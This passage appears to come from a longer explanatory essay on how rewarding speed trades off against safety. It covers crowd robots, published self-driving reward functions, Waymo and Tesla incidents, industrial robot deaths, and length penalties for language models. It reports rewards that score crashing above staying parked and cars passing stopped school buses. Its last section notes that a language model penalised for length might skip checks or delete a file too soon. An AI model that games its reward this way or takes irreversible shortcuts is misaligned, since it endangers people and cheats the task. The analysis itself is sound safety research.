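The discounting in the Lausanne team's reward, by contrast, can favour speed even when a collision is likely. Suppose the robot can cross now in 10 seconds, with some chance of a collision halfway, or wait 30 seconds to cross safely. At γ = 0.9, the reward favours crossing now unless the chance of a collision is above 67%. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is still 21%. Their simulated robots seldom faced such a choice because a safe route was usually quick, but a robot in a packed station might face it often.

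Raising the collision penalty lowers these thresholds. But if the penalty is large enough and no route is completely safe, the robot will freeze, much as the stronger collision penalty made GT Sophy timid. Time pressure also can't get a robot moving if its planner finds no safe path. The cafeteria planner with the most unsafe runs already aimed to arrive quickly, and it improved only when it could predict that people would make room.

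A robot can sometimes avoid choosing between speed and safety by following people who are going its way. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a learned policy picks a suitable group of pedestrians to follow, and a separate controller plans the robot's movements. In tests with recorded and simulated crowds, the robot travelled more efficiently and safely than the methods it was compared with, and froze less often. The researchers also ran it among visitors at a public museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka without retraining it.

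## Reward functions for self-driving cars

For the simulated crowd robots, the penalty for hitting someone was a quarter of the reward for reaching the goal. In several published reward functions for self-driving cars, the collision penalty is less than 1% of the reward for a successful trip. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 driving papers and reconstructed the reward functions of ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and the events that end an episode, so they wrote to the other nine papers' authors.

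### Crashing, parking and arriving

The comparison covered three trips: one in which the car reaches its destination, one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would rank the crash last. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine give a higher reward to the trip that ends in a crash than to staying parked.

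A 2019 reward function by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, for a roundabout in the driving simulator CARLA, can give a car more points for driving fast and crashing than for staying parked. Every tenth of a second, the car earns up to 5 points for its speed and loses 0.1 for the time taken. It also loses 10 points for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane. A car that earns the full 5 points for speed throughout has 612.5 points after 12.5 seconds. If it then leaves the lane and crashes, it loses 11 and finishes with 601.5. A car that stays parked until the 50-second time limit finishes with −50.

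This doesn't mean that a well-trained car would crash on purpose, because a crash still loses half of the 1,225 points that a complete trip is worth, nearly all of it in points the car would have earned later. The low penalty matters more when the car is blocked. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle that never moves. A person would wait, but under the roundabout reward the car loses 1 point for each second it waits, so hitting the obstacle scores better than waiting much longer than ten seconds.

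### From reward weights to kilometres per collision

The two remaining rewards rank the three trips correctly, so the question for them is how much risk they tolerate. Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point, with driving as the risky plan and staying parked as the safe one. They express it as a success rate p:

p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash) = G(parked)

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

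p/(1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

The numerator is what the car loses by crashing instead of staying parked, and the denominator is what it gains by arriving.

One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, who trained a simulated car to cross intersections. The car loses 0.01 on every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and earns 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing is 20 m long and takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps. The returns are then:

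- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- parked until the 20-second limit: −100 × 0.01 = −1

At the indifference point, p = 0.83, the car makes 9.1/1.8, or about 5.06, successful crossings per crash. Adding the half crossing that ends in the crash gives 5.56 crossings of 20 m, or 0.11 km per collision. A policy that crashes less often than that scores better than one that never drives.

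The other reward is from LeTS-Drive (2019), a system for driving through crowds. It subtracts 0.1 per step, 0.1 for each step with acceleration or braking, and 1,000 · (v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v. (The appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the speed term. The value in the table follows from the stated weights and gives the published result of 1.02 km.)

| Reward or driver | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Kilometres per collision |
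|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | No minimum |
| City driving in CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | No minimum |
| Highway, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | No minimum |
| City driving in CARLA, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | No minimum |
| Drunk US driver aged 16–17 | | | | about 2,000 |
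| Sober US driver aged 16–17 | | | | about 75,000 |

"No minimum" means that driving earns more reward than parking even if every trip ends in a crash. The human figures are based on comparisons by Knox and colleagues, who used police-reported crashes. They put the crash rate allowed by the most cautious reward at 2,000 times that of a drunk teenager, and assume that alcohol raises a teenager's risk 37-fold.

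These are rough estimates. Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route where a paper gave too little information about it, and they assumed near-perfect driving up to the crash. They also left out discounting, although most of the agents trained with it. For the intersection, including the paper's discount factor of 0.99 changes the result only from 0.11 to about 0.14 km. The comparison with people is unfair to this reward, because its 20 m are all within an intersection, while the human figures average over every kind of road. But even if drunk teenagers crashed 100 times as often per kilometre at intersections, they would still crash only once every 20 km.

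The collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to be about 180,000, instead of 10, to require 2,000 km per collision, and nearly 7 million to require 75,000 km.

### Driving at all and driving faster

The test measures how much risk a car should accept to drive at all, not to arrive sooner. The 2017 CARLA reward fails it badly because the collision penalty is weak, not because the incentive to hurry is strong. The reward consists mostly of a progress reward, which creates no time pressure without discounting. As Knox and colleagues read its weights, a wreck halfway through a trip subtracts 0.00002 for the damage and 2 for ending up outside the lane, while the half already driven adds 500.

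In the intersection reward, the time penalty of 0.01 per step roughly halves the indifference point, which would otherwise be 0.21 km per collision. A longer time limit lowers it too. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when the car's view was blocked, and a car that stays parked that long loses 3 instead of 1. If the crossing still takes 4 seconds, the indifference point falls to 47 m per collision. A designer could easily lengthen a time limit without realising that the car can then crash more often and still score better than if it stayed parked.

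LeTS-Drive's reward gives nothing for arriving, so its time penalty is the only reason to drive. Without it, staying parked would score best.

Applying the grid-world method to the same returns gives the risk worth taking to save time under each reward. Crossing the intersection a second sooner raises the return by 0.05, and a crash lowers it by about 10.95, so the faster crossing has the higher expected return if it adds less than a 0.46% chance of a crash, or about one in 220. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, the limit is about one in 2,300.

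Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in money, which would make trade-offs between time and safety easier to judge. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, saving a second justifies an added chance of death of about one in two billion. Most collisions aren't fatal, so the acceptable chance of a collision would be higher, but still far below one in 220.

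### Near misses

A reward that penalises only collisions gives the same score to a car that passes a cyclist with 10 cm to spare and one that leaves 1.5 m. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner identify this as a weakness of the usual collision penalty. An agent could still learn to leave room if passing too close sometimes led to a crash in training. But if the simulated cyclist always rides straight, the agent has no reason to keep a margin, just as the braking mass had none with perfect brakes. Near misses also frighten people, and a collision penalty doesn't account for that.

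One remedy is to penalise near misses directly. *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation* (2021) rewards driving close to the 50 km/h limit and penalises near-collisions. The penalty discourages small gaps, but it is as large as the one for a collision.

A graded penalty can use time to collision (TTC):

r = −1/TTC when TTC is below a threshold, otherwise 0

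A car 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds and loses 0.5 reward per step. At 1 second it loses 1. The penalty therefore applies while the car can still brake. However, a car that follows 2 m behind another at the same speed has an infinite TTC, so this term alone does not penalize tailgating.

Other designers scale the collision penalty by impact speed, as LeTS-Drive does. Its formula gives a penalty of about 2,300 for a collision at walking pace (1.35 m/s) and about 100,000 for one at 10 m/s. This creates an incentive to brake even when the car can no longer avoid the crash, but it still doesn't penalise near misses.

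### A reward that measures risk

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, combined these remedies. Their car receives a reward of up to 1 per step for progress, in proportion to its speed, with smaller terms for driving style and comfort. The penalty for a collision is between 25 and 50, depending on impact speed. There is no penalty for running out of time, because a car may need to wait for others at an intersection.

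The new part is a risk penalty, which compares the actual gap to other vehicles and obstacles with a desired clearance r. Along one direction, and with the settings for following another car, it is

penalty = 1/(1 + (gap/r)⁴)⁴

The penalty is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the desired clearance, 0.06 at the full clearance and almost zero at twice that distance. Half of the risk term uses fixed clearances. The other half adapts them to speed, using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of worst-case rules for safe distances. For a car behind another, the rule assumes that the leader brakes as hard as possible while the follower accelerates for a reaction time ρ and only then brakes gently:

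r = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead)

Here v and v_lead are the speeds of the follower and the leader, a is the follower's acceleration, and b and b_lead are their braking rates. With the paper's values (ρ = 0.3 s, a = 6, b = 4 and b_lead = 8 m/s²), two cars travelling at 4 m/s should be 4.7 m apart. Tailgating at equal speeds now reduces the reward. For crossing traffic, the speed-dependent half uses TTC instead, rising from 0 when TTC is 7 seconds to 1 when it is 0.7 seconds.

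The progress reward and the risk penalty each have a maximum of 1 per step, so they cancel out for a car at top speed and maximum risk. The researchers trained agents in the CARLA driving simulator with three versions of the reward and tested them at three unfamiliar intersections without traffic lights. All three versions included the collision penalty. The table shows results for the lightest and heaviest traffic.

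| Reward | Traffic | Collisions | Left the road | Share of route completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and traffic rules | Light | 42.5% | 23.2% | 57% | 2.75 m/s |
| With style and comfort | Light | 35.5% | 0.2% | 72% | 3.26 m/s |
| With style, comfort and risk | Light | 19.6% | 7.3% | 79% | 3.47 m/s |
| Progress and traffic rules | Heavy | 61.9% | 16.7% | 43% | 2.42 m/s |
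| With style and comfort | Heavy | 62.7% | 0.0% | 52% | 2.91 m/s |
| With style, comfort and risk | Heavy | 38.8% | 12.8% | 63% | 2.78 m/s |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that the risk term reduced collisions by 21% on average. This figure matches the percentage-point difference from the version with style and comfort terms, so the relative reduction was about 40%. The cars also got further along their routes and drove slightly faster in light traffic. The reward for progress had not changed, so much of the danger came from missing information about risk rather than the incentive to move.

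Cars with the risk term left the road more often than those with only the style and comfort terms, so part of the gain came from replacing one kind of failure with another. The combined failure rate fell from 36% to 27% in light traffic and from 63% to 52% in heavy traffic. Even 27% is a very high failure rate for cars moving at walking or jogging speed.

A simpler experiment by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, shows how much the effect can depend on the learning algorithm. In a toy racing game, they raised the penalty for driving near or beyond the edge of the track from 1 to 200, while keeping a penalty of 1 per step. Over 1,000 test episodes, a PPO agent left the track 721 times under the original reward and 5 times under the new one. A DDPG agent left it 771 and 769 times, and a DQN agent never left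 it under either reward. Wu and colleagues also lengthened the training episodes and raised the reward for covering new track, so the penalty may not explain all of PPO's improvement.

### How common these terms are

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) classifies the rewards in about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator. Its table lists 72 papers with a collision penalty, 59 with a term for speed, 26 with a reward for reaching the goal and 14 with a reward for distance covered. Explicit time terms are rare. Four papers penalise running out of time, one penalises every step, and one rewards fast completion. Terms for near misses are about as rare. Three papers reward distance from obstacles, two penalise a short time to collision, and one penalises near misses with pedestrians.

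Most of the pressure to keep moving therefore comes from speed terms. Many of these penalise driving above a target speed as well as below it, so they don't reward unlimited speed. But designers usually set the target at the speed limit whatever the traffic or weather, according to the 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues, so these terms can still penalise a car for slowing down when it should.

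Small collision penalties also continued to appear after Knox and colleagues criticized them. The reward in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives 1.5 for each unit of distance and subtracts 5 for a collision. If the unit is a metre, 3.3 m of driving offsets the collision penalty.

### Changing one weight at a time

The most direct way to measure how rewarding speed affects safety would be to change only the reward's weight on speed and count collisions. *Episodic Future Thinking Mechanism for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) changes only that weight and finds that raising it brings cars closer to their target speed, but this comparison doesn't cover collisions.

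The closest to a full test is *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark whose simulated cars adjust their behaviour to the reward weights the user sets. With the standard settings, the cars caused a collision in 3.7% of cases. Cutting the collision penalty to a tenth raised this to 4.9%. Switching off the time-to-collision (TTC) term raised it by 1.1 percentage points and made the cars 0.74 m/s faster. Halving the speed limit slowed them by 2.23 m/s, but neither this nor any of the remaining changes moved the collision rate by more than 0.3 percentage points. In this benchmark, then, penalising short times to collision affected the collision rate more than the cars' speed did. But changing a speed limit isn't the same as changing the reward for speed, and a stronger reward for speed might also make cars leave smaller gaps.

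Rewarding progress less can make a car fail more often. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trains a simulated car to avoid a collision while recovering from a skid. The standard policy succeeded 81.8% of the time. Halving the progress weight lowered the success rate, apparently because the car needs some incentive to complete the manoeuvre. Raising the safety weight by 50% also lowered it, by making the car too cautious.

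### Tuning by trial and error

One practical reason for lenient penalties is that a heavy penalty can teach an unskilled car not to drive, much as the impact penalty taught the robot hand to touch nothing. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) describes the weight on desired speed as the setting that makes a policy aggressive or conservative, and warns that too small a weight can leave the car standing still. Designers therefore train a car, watch how it drives, adjust the weights and try again. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. Designers can argue that if the car drives well in the simulator, it doesn't matter that the weights put an absurd value on a crash.

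Knox and colleagues answer that an agent needs lenient penalties only while it is learning. A designer could start with a small collision penalty and raise it to a realistic value as the car improves, as the drone researchers did when they added obstacles in stages. Knox and colleagues do accept that tuning catches the worst mistakes, and suggest this is why they found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, such as a progress reward that a car could collect by driving in circles.

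In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then tested the method by giving 30 experts a small grid world in which an agent has 200 steps to eat as often as possible. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The experts chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

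Even in this simple task, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy differed substantially from what they wanted. They tended to treat the reward as a grade for each situation, while the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. A modest reward for not being thirsty is sensible as a grade, but an agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking can earn more from it than from eating. The roundabout reward has the same problem. Five points for good speed may look reasonable next to minus ten for a crash, but the car collects the five points ten times a second.

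Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward, so it worked less well with algorithms or settings other than the ones they had chosen. In separate experiments with 5,196 rewards for the same kind of task, changing the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm largely changed which rewards worked best. A driving reward tuned at one discount factor may therefore need retuning at another. The evidence comes from a grid world, but a driving reward has more terms that its designers could get wrong.

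Watching a car drive also reveals little about rare crashes. Under the intersection reward, saving a second is worth an extra crash risk of 0.46%. At that extra risk, a designer who watched 100 crossings would have a 63% chance of seeing no additional crash. The reward therefore has to be right about risks too small to notice, or someone has to measure them separately over many more trips.

Some researchers have built tools to help tune rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward's ranking of trips agrees with a person's, which extends the comparison of crashing and parking to many more cases. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts revised driving rewards over four rounds as a program proposed new road situations to design for. The researchers judged the resulting behaviour by seven checks, including collisions, leaving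 the track and stopping. They kept these checks out of the reward, so the cars were not trained to pass them.

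## Incidents with deployed cars and robots

Researchers publish the rewards they use in simulators, but neither Waymo nor Tesla has published the training objective behind the cars it puts on the road. The public evidence is mostly complaints, police citations, videos and recall reports. These can show that a car drove aggressively, but not why it did. If a car speeds past a school, it may have misread a sign, its maker may have set a higher speed, or its training may have put too much weight on saving time.

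To attribute an incident to time pressure, an investigator would need the training objective, to see how strongly it favours speed. They would also need logs showing what the machine detected and which other actions it evaluated. The most informative evidence would come from testing a second version of the software that differed only in giving less weight to time. If that version behaved well in the same situation, the weight on time would be a likely cause.

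### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Drivers there must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety, described an incident in Atlanta in which a Waymo car stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it. The car passed close to children who were getting off, then went down the road past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025.

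Waymo recalled the software in December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that stop them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused the fault until a software release, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

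The preference for moving over waiting was meant here to clear the road for others, not to arrive sooner, though it resembles time pressure. The behaviour also appeared only when the predictions changed. Comparing the releases before and after that change is close to the test an investigator would want, but the releases differ in their predictions rather than in the weight on time.

According to the recall report, the new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. But the same update included other improvements to driving near school buses, so a drop in violations would not show how much the changed priority had contributed.

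The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, from 25 September to 14 November 2025, and no collisions. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles.

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations in all by mid-January and that it asked Waymo to stop driving at the times children ride the buses.

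On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents the regulator had identified happened after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

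Most of the incidents came after the fix, so violations continued, but the fix may still have had an effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Even if the fix had halved the weekly rate, most incidents could still have come after it.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause, a mistake by a remote human assistant. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, the car prompted an assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles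 during that stop. The car had waited for the assistant's answer, although on a video of the street it would seem to have lost patience.

In a separate case on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. Waymo reported minor injuries to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. Time pressure could matter in such a case by making the car drive faster before the child appears. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 6.3 m to stop from 10 m/s but 3.1 m from 7 m/s. An investigator would therefore want to know whether a version of the software with less incentive to keep moving would have approached the parked cars more slowly.

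### More assertive, with fewer crashes

Waymo has openly changed how forcefully its cars drive. SFist (2025) reported in June that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes more examples in and around San Francisco, including an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers. One regular passenger said that the cars now pass closer to other vehicles than a human driver would.

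Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" and could not have expanded in San Francisco otherwise. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around it, because waiting behind it would obstruct the road.

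This is the freezing robot problem on a public street, and Waymo responded by deliberately making its cars less cautious. It hasn't explained whether it changed a reward, a rule or the examples the cars learn from. Ludwick declined to discuss particular violations, so it is unclear whether the U-turn came from the same change.

Waymo's cars have a good crash record. By the end of March 2026, they had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver. Waymo (2026) calculates that they had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault. In September, Waymo updated the distance to 271 million miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). It estimated that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, again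 an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, using a broader count of crashes, found a smaller but still large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate is one crash per 1.26 million km, whereas about one per kilometre would be acceptable under the most cautious of the published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues analysed. Either Waymo's objective is far stricter than those rewards, or other safeguards and testing prevent most of the crashes it would allow.

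The advantage varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's figures as 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Assertive driving may explain the smaller advantage in San Francisco, since Ludwick named that city as the reason for driving assertively, but so may the city's crowding and hills. A comparison between cities cannot separate these explanations.

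Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes was 91% when Bindley wrote in December 2025 and reached 95% by September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes Than Humans* (2026). This gives no sign that assertive driving made serious crashes more common. However, the totals don't provide a before-and-after comparison, because they mix old and new software, and Waymo added cities and made other changes over the same period. Quartz (2026) notes another limitation, which is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

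On this evidence, Waymo's cars have become more aggressive without becoming riskier than human drivers. But crash rates don't capture all dangerous driving. None of the violations in the recall report involved a collision, so these statistics would not include them. A car that often passes stopped school buses could eventually hit a child, even if its crash record has been excellent so far.

### Tesla's speed profiles

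Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. The driver can choose among speed profiles. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) reports that Tesla promoted the profile on social media for drivers who are running late.

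Here people set the time pressure directly, because Tesla decided to offer a faster profile and the driver decides to use it. Even if a learned policy carries out the manoeuvres, the higher speed is a design decision, not an accident of learning. A single policy can support several such settings, as in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, where the simulated cars have adjustable reward weights. Tesla hasn't published how its profiles work.

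Some drivers reported that Teslas in Mad Max mode exceeded speed limits, and NHTSA asked Tesla for information. The regulator added that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). NHTSA was already investigating 2.9 million Teslas over 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. It opened that investigation about a week before Tesla released Mad Max mode, so those reports are not evidence about the mode.

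In September 2026, a Belgian road-safety group published a test of Tesla's Full Self-Driving around Brussels. The system exceeded the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). Driving through a 500 m zone at 40 km/h instead of 30 km/h saves 15 seconds and raises the car's kinetic energy by 78%.

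The speeding may have come mostly from misread speed limits rather than pressure to arrive quickly. A Belgian safety group also found that the system often misreads speed limits, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) notes in a link to related coverage. A car that mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone will speed even if its objective penalizes speeding severely. If the logs showed that the car had read the sign correctly and still exceeded the limit, the objective or the chosen profile would be a better explanation.

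Tesla's driverless taxis face a similar complaint. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether they exceed the limit in active school zones, and the agency opened an evaluation of the petition on 9 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved. It lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. Since school-zone limits often apply only at certain hours, a car could register the ordinary limit correctly and still miss the lower one.

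An automated system can be involved in a crash without having caused it. In July 2026, federal investigators confirmed that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Anyone who counted crashes of cars equipped with the system without checking who was in control would include this one.

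### Deaths involving industrial robots

Industrial robots have a longer accident record than driverless cars, but most of them follow a path and speed that an engineer programmed instead of learning their own. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related deaths in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. Typically a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

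Investigations of individual incidents found the same pattern. In 1984 NIOSH investigated the death of a die-casting operator who had gone past a safety rail into a robot's work area, apparently to clean up scrap metal. The robot pinned him against a steel pole. In 2016 a worker at a car-parts factory in Alabama entered a robot station with colleagues to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted and crushed her. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration cited the company for not using procedures that keep machines from starting during maintenance.

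Neither robot took a risk to save time. Each carried out its program without detecting that someone was there. If hurry contributed, it was probably because people wanted to restart a stopped line quickly.

Safety standards therefore limit the machine's motion whatever program or policy controls it. Under ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, a fence usually keeps people out, and a switch stops the robot when someone opens the gate. When a person guides the robot from inside the fence, its tool may move no faster than 25 cm/s. A robot that shares its space with people must stop before it reaches them or keep the force of any contact within limits.

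A companion specification, ISO/TS 15066, converts a force limit F into a speed limit. It treats the body as a spring of stiffness k:

v = F/√(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

For a brief blow to the chest, the specification gives a force limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a body mass of 40 kg. If the robot's moving parts have an effective mass of 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and the robot may move at up to 0.63 m/s. The fingertip that arrived at 2.24 m/s, which saved it a few steps of penalty, was moving at more than three times that speed. When a robot can trap someone against a fixed object, as in the 1984 accident, the force limit for the chest falls to 140 N.

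A separate safety controller enforces the robot's speed limit and stops the robot if it exceeds it. The controller doesn't change the policy's objective, so a policy rewarded for finishing quickly may run the robot at the limit most of the time. The limit makes collisions less harmful, but the policy doesn't learn from it to avoid them.

### What outsiders can check

None of the public records for these cars includes a full training objective or a version of the software that differs only in how heavily it weights time. The table lists what is available.

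| Incident | Public information about the objective | Public record of events | Cause that the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | A description of one priority | Waymo's summary, and NHTSA's account of the Atlanta case | Moving to clear the road, triggered by new predictions |
| Waymo in Austin, January 2026 | None | NTSB's preliminary account, which draws on video | A wrong answer from a remote assistant |
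| Waymo in Santa Monica, January 2026 | None | NHTSA's outline | Not yet known |
| Tesla's Mad Max mode | A description of the profile | Drivers' reports | A faster setting, if the reports are accurate |
| Tesla in Belgium | None | Results of a road test | Misread limits, a chosen speed or both |
| Tesla and school zones | None | Four reports, with videos | Not yet known |
| Fatal Tesla crash | None | Investigators' finding | The driver overrode the system |

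Tesla's driving profiles offer outsiders their best chance of a controlled comparison. A tester could drive the same route many times with the same car and software, changing only the profile between Hurry and Mad Max, and count speeding and close passes. This would measure the effect of the setting, but it might not show the effect of rewarding speed, because the profiles also differ in lane changes and may adjust the software's plans without any difference in training.

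Waymo could run the full comparison itself, but it would take a long time on real roads. Suppose a smaller weight on time halved the rate of school-bus citations from one per 1.2 million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, Waymo would have to drive each version about 55 million miles. At two million miles a week, that would take about half a year per version.

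Replaying logged encounters in a simulator would be much quicker, because every test could begin with a stopped bus. The simulated cars would need the same sensor and prediction errors as the real ones, since the fault in Waymo's cars appeared only when a new way of predicting other vehicles was combined with an old rule about getting out of their way.

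## Language models rewarded for fewer words or tool calls

Outsiders cannot test a Waymo or a Tesla with a different weight on time, but researchers routinely make this comparison with language models. They train the same model several times, changing only the penalty on length, and measure how often each version is right. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and reasoning models often write thousands of them in a chain of thought before answering. Every token takes computing time, so developers often reward models for using fewer.

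In reinforcement learning terms, a language model's state is the text so far, each new token is an action, and the episode ends when the model stops writing. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each token is therefore a per-step penalty. Many models also work as agents that call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Subtracting reward for each call is the same kind of penalty, except that each step is a whole call.

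Unlike a robot, which can drive its motors harder, a language model can finish in fewer steps only by leaving something out. Leaving out repetition does no harm, but the model might instead skip a check, guess an answer it could have worked out, or take an irreversible action too soon, such as deleting a file before finding out whether anyone needs it.

### A penalty on length

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, have the model write several answers to each question. An answer of length L earns

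r = 1 − α · σ((L − m)/s) if it is correct, otherwise 0

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers to that question, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The function σ rises from 0 for very short answers to 1 for very long ones and equals 0.5 at the average length. With α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.80, and one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89.

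A long correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, but shorter reasoning may make a wrong answer more likely. At α = 0.4, shortening an answer of average length by one standard deviation raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of being right by more than about a tenth, for example from 80% to below 72%. At α = 0.1, the largest drop that shortening can offset is from 80% to about 78%.

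Arora and Zanette prove that their reward preserves accuracy if the model can learn to answer every question correctly. Real models get some questions wrong however long they reason, so the proof doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy in practice.

The learning algorithm can also make a weak penalty strong. GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. On an easy question where every answer is correct, the rewards differ only in the length term. If they are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the score of the shortest answer becomes

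(α/2)/(α/√12) = √3

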